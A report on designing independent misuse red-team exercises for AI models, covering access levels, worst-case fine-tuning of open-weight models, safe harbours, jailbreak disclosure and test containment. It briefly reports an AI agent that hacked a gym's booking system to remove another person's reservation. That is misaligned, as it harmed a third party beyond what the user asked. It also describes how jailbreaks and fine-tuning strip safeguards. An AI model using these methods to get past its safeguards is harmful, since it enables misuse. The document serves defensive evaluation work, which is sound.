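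Publication rights work best if the parties settle them before testing starts, when nobody knows whether the results will be embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues describe a process in which the evaluator shows the developer a draft, and the developer has a limited time to correct factual errors and request the removal of sensitive information. The evaluator keeps control of the text and says whether any removal affects its conclusions. Some agreements could also let the developer block the findings, as long as the public learned that a review took place. That might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but developers could then allow favorable findings to be published and block unfavorable ones.

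Misuse red teams need to redact more than most evaluators, because a full account of a successful attack would help people repeat it. They can keep the method secret and still publish the goal, hours, pay, access and number of answered requests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. The published account should also cover the terms of the engagement, because readers can allow for a tester's dependence on the developer only if they know about it.

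### Legal duties and promises in December 2026

| Measure | What it requires or promises | Does it cover misuse testing? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk | It can, because evaluations may include attacks on safeguards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers have a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The audit checks compliance and need not include an attack |
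| California SB 813 | Evaluators can obtain a state designation as independent verification organisations | No developer has to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | No |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI give outsiders employee-like access | It could, but most of the completed work concerns misbehaving AI agents |
| White House accord | Companies are encouraged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | An audit alone would be enough |

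The EU's code, which accompanies the AI Act, comes closest to requiring outside misuse tests. The Act itself requires adversarial testing of the riskiest general-purpose models. But the rules on who counts as independent were still unsettled in mid-2026. On 12 June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications external evaluators should have.

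Illinois also requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and "the effectiveness of mitigations". A developer could apparently meet this requirement by describing very limited use of outsiders. The yearly audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law. An auditor might ask for red-team results as evidence, but the law's wording doesn't require anyone to attack the safeguards.

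California's two laws, passed in September 2026, regulate evaluators more than developers and may eventually make it easier to find a qualified tester. A national bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER AI Act, would go further by requiring large developers to undergo an assessment by licensed evaluators every six months. Kalkar and colleagues describe it as still a proposal in their survey of the field.

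The accord of 29 September is voluntary. CNBC quotes it as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which leaves them free to choose the evaluator and what it examines.

Anthropic has done the most to carry out the September pledges. By 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, although METR and Redwood had already investigated one of its security incidents on site. Charnock and colleagues note that, for that investigation, OpenAI could redact any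 nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms.

Very little of this is misuse testing. METR's published reviews up to early November deal with misaligned AI systems and automated research. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, comes closest to misuse. It is reviewing Anthropic's evidence and argument in the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish the review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Faculty's planned work includes adversarial testing, but Anthropic had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

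The newer promises add to existing pre-release tests by giving access to a company's internal systems, which helps most with risks that arise inside the company. A developer that wants independent evidence about misuse will have to arrange a separate exercise.

### A team for the invented developer

The hypothetical developer needs four testers, three graders, including one in reserve, and someone to run the exercise. It is too small to expect help from a government institute. Its own staff know the safeguards best, but they helped build them, and the launch is a week away.

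The developer asks three non-profit organisers for their terms and draws one at random. An organiser then gains less by hinting that it will be lenient, but the protection is weaker than having a regulator choose, because the developer still writes the shortlist. The developer pays the organiser a flat fee and deposits the full $72,000 for wages and bonuses before testing starts. Any unspent bonus goes back to the developer, so the organiser gains nothing from a pass or a failure.

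The organiser picks three experienced jailbreakers and one specialist in the subject of the requests. It also keeps a reserve list in case new testers are needed because of the result. It will replace two of the four testers before the repeat test in three months. Nobody involved may sell the developer other services. The organiser and graders may not own shares in the developer, and testers must disclose any they own.

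One of the developer's employees answers the outside team's questions about the safeguards but doesn't grade anything. Meanwhile, the developer's own red team attacks the same version separately. Its findings don't affect the verdict, but if both teams find the same weakness, an attacker could probably find it too.

The contract lets the organiser publish, within 60 days, the goal, the team's ties to the developer, the pay, the hours and the number of answers. The developer has two weeks to request cuts, which may cover only attack methods, dangerous content and listed trade secrets. The organiser marks each cut. A non-disclosure agreement bars the testers from disclosing the methods they used, but not from saying whether they reached the goal.

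The organiser pays the graders a flat fee, so their pay doesn't depend on what they decide about the nine incomplete answers. The graders also don't know which tester wrote which answer. If the third grader has to settle a disagreement, the organiser publishes the split.

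## Deciding how much access to give

The developer has to decide what the four testers in the invented exercise can see and change through their accounts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides access into broad kinds. Testers with black-box access send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the system, and white-box access gives testers full access to the system, including the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

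A misuse exercise needs a finer scale, because much of what protects a commercial model lies in the classifiers, monitoring and bans around it.

### Seven levels of access

| Access level | Attacker it represents | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the product | A novice with one account | Whether the whole system, bans included, stops a casual attacker | Which safeguard stopped them |
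| API use without bans | Someone who keeps replacing banned accounts | How long refusals and classifiers hold against persistence | How much time and money bans would cost |
| Knowledge of how the safeguards work | A former employee, or an outsider with leaked documents | Weaknesses in the design | How long an uninformed attacker would need |
| Safeguards switched off one at a time | Someone who has already beaten one of them | How much each safeguard contributes | How the complete system performs |
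| The pre-mitigation model | Someone who has beaten them all | What harmful help the model can give | Anything about the safeguards |
| Fine-tuning through an API | A customer who retrains the model on the developer's machines | Whether retraining undoes the refusals, and whether the developer notices | What someone could do on their own machines |
| The weights | A thief, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model | The worst that a modified model could do | How well the developer's hosted safeguards hold |

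Giving testers the same access as ordinary users is the most realistic option, but ordinary use is hard to reproduce before launch. Ahmad and colleagues note that even a pre-release version with safeguards in place may lack the policy enforcement that the finished product will have. Testers may therefore not face the bans that would stop them in the finished product.

Attackers can learn a good deal about safeguards from published papers and by trial and error. NIST says the red team should know at least as much as attackers do. The AI Security Institute asks for more, including regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, details of the planned safeguards and the results of internal tests.

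Switching safeguards off one at a time shows whether each catches what the others miss. Suppose one classifier reads requests, another reads answers, and each lets through 10 of every 100 harmful attempts on its own. If their failures are unrelated, only about one attempt in 100 gets past both. If the same disguises fool both, all 10 still get through, and the second classifier adds nothing. Testers who see only the final answer can't tell where the protection comes from, which is one of Casper and colleagues' objections to black-box testing.

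Testers need a pre-mitigation model that has had the later training that makes a model useful. Ahmad and colleagues say that very early versions, which lack this training, are harder to work with and generally don't show everything the model can do. Testers who get one may conclude that the model is harmless when it is only hard to work with. The AI Security Institute asks for a "helpful-only" version, which tries to help with every request.

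Red-teamers should be able to fine-tune the model if the developer sells fine-tuning to customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from both Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could reach only through OpenAI's API. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the training data, keep its classifiers running on the retrained model and close the account, but it can do none of these once somebody has downloaded the weights. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that restricting open-weight models does not address the more basic vulnerability.

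### Finding the lowest level that is enough

NIST recommends that developers look for the lowest level of access at which the red team reaches its goal. The lower that level, the more people could reach the same goal.

The invented developer's goal is 30 answers within 100 hours per tester. Assuming the graders accept enough of the incomplete answers, an experienced tester still needs 30 hours of work to find the safeguards' one serious weakness. With ordinary accounts, a ban after every three hours of work would interrupt the search nine times. If the tester needs nine hours to set up a new account after each ban, the search takes 111 hours, which exceeds the 100-hour limit.

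| Access | Time needed to reach the goal | Within 100 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | 111 hours | No |
| API without bans | 30 hours | Yes |
| API without bans, and testers see when a classifier fires | 10 hours | Yes |
| Pre-mitigation model | No search needed | Yes, because graders mark against its answers |

The lowest sufficient level is API use without bans. The novice doesn't have that, so the safeguards seem to pass, but only because bans add 81 hours and the budget happens to be 100 hours. A novice working 40 hours a week would finish in under three weeks. If ready-made accounts were on sale for $50 each, nine replacements would cost $450 and take hardly any time. The developer therefore needs to report both which level was sufficient and how long each level took.

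A single team testing at several levels of access should start with the least and move up, because testers can't forget what they learned from watching the classifiers fire. That takes a long time if the safeguards are strong, since the team may use all its allotted hours at each level.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose giving testers full access to the system, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, then removing some of these advantages in each later round. The aim is to find the minimum defences the developer needs to detect and block an attack. The exercises would run on separate test systems. The proposal was designed for attacks by people who tamper with a model during its development, for example by planting hidden behaviour in it, rather than for users who ask a finished model for harmful help.

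A similar approach could still work for misuse. If well-informed testers can't get past the complete safeguards, the developer can probably skip the rounds that give testers less information. If they succeed, the next round needs new people, because the same testers would repeat the attack they had found. Four new testers at each of three levels would cost the hypothetical developer $96,000 in wages alone.

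A cheaper method is to have the best-informed testers search for attacks, then try any they find from an ordinary account. This would show whether an attack works with ordinary access, but not how long an ordinary user would take to discover it.

### Making up for attackers' time and numbers

A red team may need more access than the attacker it represents, as NIST recognises, because it has fewer people and less time. The four testers have 400 hours between them. If a thousand people each spend 20 hours trying to jailbreak the model after launch, they will spend 20,000 hours in total, 50 times as many.

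Extra access lets the team find weaknesses faster. A tester who can't be banned and can see the classifiers finds the weakness in 10 hours instead of 111. At that rate, 400 hours of testing equal about 4,400 hours with ordinary accounts, which is still less than a quarter of the hours the crowd can put in.

The conversion is rough because it is based on a single weakness. Seeing when a classifier fires helps a tester get around it, but may not help with a weakness elsewhere. Extra access also makes up for a shortage of time better than for a shortage of testers. A thousand people bring languages, professions and habits that four testers don't have, and some will try things the four would never think of.

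### The case for deep access

Casper and colleagues argue that outside testers should get white-box and outside-the-box access when the stakes are high, even for a model that the public will reach only through an API. With the weights, testers can use software to calculate which changes to a request are most likely to make the model fail, and to find strange-looking inputs that a person would be very unlikely to think of. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether safety training hid some of its abilities without removing them. A developer that knows which black-box tests are coming can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

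Attackers can get some of these benefits without the target model's weights. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on an open-weight model and then tried them on the closed models. A test limited to hand-written prompts could therefore underestimate what outsiders can do.

The paper covers audits in general, including tests for bias, and its case is weaker for misuse of language models. Calculated attacks work better on images, where software can change a pixel slightly, than on text, where it has to swap whole words or parts of words. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods are competitive against language models and that attacks written or guided by people are among the most effective. A skilled jailbreaker with an API account may therefore find more than a mediocre one with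 access to the weights.

### The case for realistic access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, and that stronger access needs a reason. Its main argument for black-box testing is that the results show how the system behaves in practice. Black-box testing also avoids some of the risks of stronger access.

Giving testers more access can make the results misleading. If testers succeed using the model's weights, the developer might wrongly conclude that a novice with an API account could do the same, and then delay releasing a safe model or add classifiers that refuse legitimate questions. Testers could also pass what they learn about the safeguards to attackers or competitors, or steal the weights.

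Casper and colleagues take the risk of leaks seriously, but they think developers can reduce it to a level they already accept from their own employees. Employees may even pose a greater risk to trade secrets than outsiders do, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. However, this comparison supports giving access to a handful of outsiders more strongly than it supports giving access to a hundred.

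Whether results from deep access are misleading depends on how the developer uses them. A tester may need inside knowledge to find a jailbreak that anyone who learns the method can then use from an ordinary account. Such a jailbreak is a real danger to the public, although the time the tester took to find it doesn't show how long an outsider would need. An attack that works only on a retrained copy of the weights doesn't threaten a model offered through an API unless someone steals the weights. Retesting each finding with only the access an attacker would have should distinguish these cases most of the time.

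### Access without a copy of the weights

The risk of the weights being stolen is often a poor reason to refuse deeper access, since only the last of the seven levels requires testers to have a copy of them. The AI Security Institute's requests include a helpful-only model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning through an API. A developer can provide all of these on its own machines.

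Casper and colleagues describe a research API that could let testers run almost any analysis of the model's inner workings without copying its weights. Such an API is difficult to build safely because testers may be able to reconstruct the weights from other information about the model's calculations. The developer would also need a way to object to particular requests, and somebody would have to settle the disputes. Casper and colleagues call designing such an API an open research problem.

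Developers could also run the testers' code for them. Testers would get full access to a mock model, write their tests on it, and send the tests to the developer to run on the real one. This suits automated tests but not human jailbreakers, who decide what to try next after reading each refusal. If finding a weakness takes 150 rounds of trial and error and the developer runs one round a day, the search takes 150 days. The developer would also see the tests, which are supposed to be kept from it, and could train its safeguards on them. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests, and developers would find these hard to give if their own staff ran the code.

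Secure rooms at the developer's offices are the most practical way to give testers white-box access. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and testers can change their approach as they work. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Travel is expensive and few people can take part, so this arrangement suits a team of four but not a public bounty. It is also unclear whether a developer could enforce its security rules as firmly on visitors as on its own employees.

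None of these arrangements is enough for a developer that plans to publish a model's weights. Attackers will be able to retrain the model, so the developer has to try retraining it before release.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, the company tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which gives little evidence of how a retrained version would behave.

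The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. OpenAI's staff acted as the attacker, using the company's own training methods. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to near zero but preserved its general ability. They then made separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

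For biology, they trained the model on specialist data and taught it to make better use of a web browser. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, using four sets of questions, most of them harmless proxies for the skills an attacker would need. The retrained model was one point better than o3 on one set and worse on the other three, and it fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

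For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. This helped very little, because the original model had never refused these tasks, leaving no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general faults such as poor time management. The trained model scored below o3 on every cyber test, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. A well-funded attacker might manage that when searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

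OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance them.

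The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious in one respect. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the other models, so gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous beside them than it was. The estimate of its own worst case is less reliable, because the training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and a determined attacker might have combined the model with others. As Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, it is also risky to compare each new model only with existing ones, because small increases from successive releases could add up to a dangerous level.

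The outside review matters because OpenAI had an interest in the release. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang received an early draft, unpublished details of the method and a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent. For example, the company added training data on laboratory protocols and a new test whose questions were not available online.

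OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. The most important was to let the model make several attempts at each step in every test and keep the best, which could have raised the scores. OpenAI expected little gain, and when Wallace and colleagues tried this and other extra methods on the cyber tests, none added more than four percentage points. Reviewing a method is also a weaker check than repeating it. SecureBio tested the retrained model by hand and found it less reliable than o3, but OpenAI had done the retraining.

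### Open-weight models in 2026

Worst-case fine-tuning is now a standard recommendation, but developers don't seem to do it routinely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it a necessary step before release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a modified model can do. It also recommends testing other alterations, such as merging the model with another one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that developers need to analyse malicious fine-tuning, but says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

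There appears to be no published test of a 2026 open-weight model comparable to OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Much of their paper describes the field in 2025, so they may have missed later tests.

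The gpt-oss result is a poor guide to newer models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, a closed product, as High in biology. If the estimates hold, open-weight models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026, and a developer that repeated the test now could get a much more worrying result.

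Casper and colleagues also say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them sufficiently burdensome. A red team with the weights should therefore measure how much money, data and skill the retraining takes, as well as what the retrained model can do. A safeguard that costs an attacker $1 million to remove would stop the hypothetical novice, at least until somebody with more money published an altered copy. The developer couldn't recall that copy or the ones it had released itself. When testers found serious problems with an update to GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it couldn't have withdrawn gpt-oss in the same way.

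### Access for the invented developer

The hypothetical developer will offer its model only through an API and won't sell fine-tuning, so its four testers can't access the model's weights or fine-tune it. They use API accounts that are exempt from bans. The system records each time it would have banned them, so the organiser can estimate how much longer a novice subject to bans would have needed.

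The testers can ask an employee how the safeguards work in general, but they don't see when a classifier fires. The developer's own red team sees this and can also switch off each safeguard in turn. The graders, but not the testers, receive the pre-mitigation model's answers to the 40 requests, under strict containment.

The tester finds the weakness after 30 hours, by which time the system would have imposed nine bans, according to the record. The tester then repeats the attack from an ordinary account and gets the same 34 answers before any ban takes effect. The organiser publishes the access level with the result, and the developer agrees to commission a new exercise before it sells fine-tuning or releases the weights.

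## Keeping the exercise safe and lawful

After 30 hours, the invented exercise has produced 34 answers and a method for getting more. Many of the answers could help someone cause serious harm. If the answers or the method leak, the exercise may cause the harm the developer hoped to prevent. Testers can also break the law while doing what the developer asked, and AI models under test can reach computers whose owners never agreed to take part. A developer can plan for all these risks, but most precautions make the test less realistic or harder for outsiders to check.

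### Hazardous information

A leaked jailbreak may stop working once the developer repairs the safeguards, but attackers can still use any harmful answers that leaked. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse, and recommend controlling information, strictly restricting access and disclosing findings responsibly.

Most developers start by vetting testers. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology bounty for their name, affiliation and experience. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), only accepted participants see the harmful biology questions, and they may not share them. Vetting makes a team less like real attackers, since a skilled jailbreaker who works under a pseudonym may never apply. It also lets a developer keep out its critics. An independent organiser that vets applicants against published criteria would reduce that risk.

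The organiser can also divide the material so that nobody sees more than they need. In the invented exercise, each tester could receive only the ten requests from one stage of the plan. But a tester with ten requests can't tell whether a method works on 30 of the 40 requests. The organiser could try the method on the rest, but a method often needs rewording for each request, so this would miss some successes and make the safeguards look stronger than they are. An outside reviewer who sees only one stage can't judge whether the answers add up to a usable plan, so at least one reviewer should see everything.

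Proxy tasks remove most of the hazard, so the developer can use more testers and publish examples for outsiders to check. However, the safeguards may respond differently to the real subject. A few vetted testers can reduce this uncertainty by trying each successful method on a handful of real requests, but outsiders then have to trust the testers' report of the results.

The organiser should keep successful answers in one secure store that records who opens each file, and testers should not keep copies on their own computers. Deleting answers early protects against theft, but it prevents a later reviewer from rechecking the nine incomplete answers. The organiser could keep a sealed copy until any dispute is over. Anthropic's bounty terms allow the company to store, share and publish submissions indefinitely for safety research and model development. That helps it improve its classifiers,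 but a permanent collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to a thief.

Ahmad and colleagues say that testers can also suffer psychological harm from thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material, and they recommend mental health support and informed consent. Testers should be able to refuse to work on a subject without losing pay.

### How the law deters testers

Hired red-teamers can get permission in their contracts, but people who test released models uninvited usually can't. The uninvited testers' work is still useful. For example, outside researchers have found that some safeguards fail in less common languages.

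*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the risks these researchers face. Developers' terms of service forbid jailbreaking, so a developer can close a researcher's account or sue. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work. Some researchers choose safer subjects, or study models with downloadable weights, which they can run without an account that a developer could close. These observations come from the authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from more protection, and leave out anyone who was too worried to start.

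Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their access, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to jailbreaks, but when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

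### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the developer's disclosure policy. It treats the research as authorised, waives the terms of service that would forbid it, and says publicly that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else sues them. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer tries not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers an appeal, and restores accounts it has wrongly suspended.

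In return, researchers test only the permitted systems, respect other people's data and report weaknesses promptly. They keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer can't be the sole judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

One objection to protecting researchers is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people do, so anyone who breaks the rules loses it. That works better for lawsuits than for account bans, because a court can review someone's conduct afterwards, while a developer may have minutes to decide whether to cut off a person asking about weapons. Advance approval seems necessary for the most dangerous subjects. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits approve researchers and take responsibility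 for any misuse through their accounts, but developers might still choose only friendly partners.

A company's promise can't prevent criminal prosecution. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images, even for a test, so testers need protection from governments too.

### Protection available in 2026

NIST's draft adopts much of the proposal. It recommends that developers publish a disclosure policy and promise not to sue good-faith researchers, or restrict their accounts, if they follow it. It also suggests giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards.

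AI companies differ in the legal protection they offer red-teamers. The safe harbour in Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers ordinary security flaws but not red-teaming of models, and it applies to people who, in the company's "sole determination", act in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after reading a draft of a paper by Longpre and colleagues, who thought the scope remained ambiguous.

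In January 2026 the bug-bounty platform HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), adopters promise to refrain from legal action against researchers, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties pursue claims. These promises cover only systems the adopter owns or controls.

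The US government gives AI researchers only partial legal protection. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The Copyright Office recommended against exempting research into AI trustworthiness from section 1201 of the DMCA because it thought researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy nevertheless welcomed the ruling in *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* for clarifying that such research doesn't violate section 1201, although the ruling doesn't stop companies from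 closing researchers' accounts.

The UK has addressed one of the hardest cases, testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. In November 2025 the House of Lords heard that testers who created illegal images during such checks could face prosecution (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law the following April, ministers can now permit relevant organisations to possess generators of such images for testing, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Good intentions may not protect a tester who lacks that permission.

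### Publishing a jailbreak or reporting it privately

Publishing a jailbreak immediately warns the public and gives the developer a strong reason to fix it quickly, but anyone can copy the method until the fix is ready. If the researcher instead reports it privately and waits indefinitely, the developer can put off the fix. The usual compromise in cybersecurity is to report the flaw privately and set a deadline for publication.

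This compromise works less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws, because a repair may block one version of an attack but miss the next, and it can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It therefore helps to disclose that a jailbreak exists after a fixed period, but withhold the instructions for using it until they are safe to publish. Instructions for jailbreaks that help with biological weapons may never be safe to publish.

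In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute broadly welcomed programmes that invite outsiders to report ways to bypass safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they advised developers to define the scope clearly, address known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They supported organised reporting but left open how public the programmes should be and how to judge the severity of a bypass.

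Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the options in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026). Both work with people who find jailbreaks, and Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they have an interest in better treatment for testers. The table combines their account with the companies' own terms.

| Developer | How an outsider can report a jailbreak | Main limit |
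|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Bounty open to accepted applicants | Participants need consent to disclose even repaired weaknesses |
| Anthropic, cyber | Unpaid programme open to anyone | Covers only the model Claude Fable 5 |
| OpenAI, biology | Private bounty open to accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback tools inside the product | No way to describe the method, and no promise of action |
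| SpaceXAI | Email address | No promise of a substantive reply |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme | No dedicated route |

OpenAI's public safety bounty doesn't fill the gap, because it generally excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's disclosure policy invites people to email jailbreak reports, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they say that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report them. But emailing a report may achieve little. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was automated.

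Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let non-disclosure agreements cover harmful answers and full prompts, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Researchers could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. Eventually, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, notify every affected company at once and set a time limit for secrecy. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at an American software institute, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends AI reports into CERT/CC's process. A clearinghouse would make it harder for one company to suppress a finding, but its collection of jailbreaks for many models would need exceptional protection.

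Disagreement over severity can have large consequences. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government issued an export-control directive after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the alleged jailbreak as narrow and say the government's action shut down access to the model.

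After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that let a model discover the Log4Shell software flaw in 2021 would have been serious, but the same discovery now would score zero because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. Publishing a jailbreak can raise its score by making it easier to find. The scale could help developers and researchers agree on how urgently to act, but a developer that scores reports about its own model still has a reason to score them low.

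### Containing the models under test

Some exercises involve models that can write and run code, so a mistake can affect outsiders directly. On 4 August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed unauthorised access to GitHub, a website where programmers store code, during its evaluation of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then said it would change its evaluation protocols.

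This was a capability test rather than misuse red teaming, so the incident provides little evidence about safeguards. But a red team that tests a model with access to tools needs much the same containment, while one that only reads a model's written answers needs far less.

Written instructions aren't enough to keep a model within bounds. Inside AI Policy describes reports that an AI agent in Australia, asked to reserve a place in an early gym class, hacked the gym's system and removed someone else's reservation. The user hadn't asked for that, but the task didn't rule it out.

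Tests are safer on machines with no internet access. If the model needs websites or software libraries, the organiser can provide local copies. If a live connection is unavoidable, the network should block every address except those on an approved list, and someone should check that the blocks work before the test starts. The list may include only systems whose owners have agreed to take part, because the developer can't authorise an attack on another company's computers.

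The organiser also needs stop conditions, which are events that halt the test at once. One should be any attempt by the model to reach an unapproved address, even if the network blocks it, since the next attempt may succeed. After a stop, the organiser preserves the logs, finds out what happened and tells the owner of any system the model reached. The test restarts only after someone outside the test team has approved the repair.

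### Safety rules for the invented exercise

The organiser checks the four testers' identities and backgrounds before they see any requests, then shows all four the whole set. They use a secure system that stores every answer, and the organiser keeps a sealed copy until the repeat test in three months. The model can't run code or access the internet.

In the contract, the developer authorises the attacks, promises not to sue and agrees to restore any account it suspends by mistake. A lawyer identifies requests that could expose the testers to prosecution, and the organiser replaces those requests with proxies.

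When a tester finds the weakness in the thirtieth hour, the organiser tells the developer the same day. The developer's model hasn't launched, but the tester's method may also work on other companies' models that people already use. The contract therefore lets the organiser warn those companies and the government without the developer's permission. The organiser still publishes the result on the terms already agreed.

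The developer or the organiser can halt the exercise if dangerous material leaks. Time spent halted doesn't count towards the testers' allotted hours, so the developer can't use a safety problem to reduce their testing time.

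## What success or failure shows

If all four testers in the invented exercise had failed, the developer would have learned less than it might think, because four people is a small sample. Even a much larger team would leave a good deal of doubt.

### When nobody gets through

Suppose 50 equally skilled testers attack a model independently and none succeeds. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for how high the true rate could still be, which medical researchers can use when no patient in a small trial has a bad reaction. After n attempts with no successes, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 5.8 per cent for 50 testers. If the true rate were any higher, 50 failures in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

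At a rate of 5.8 per cent, about 58 of 1,000 such attackers would still succeed. With only four testers, the upper bound is 53 per cent, so the developer couldn't rule out that half of all similar attackers would succeed.

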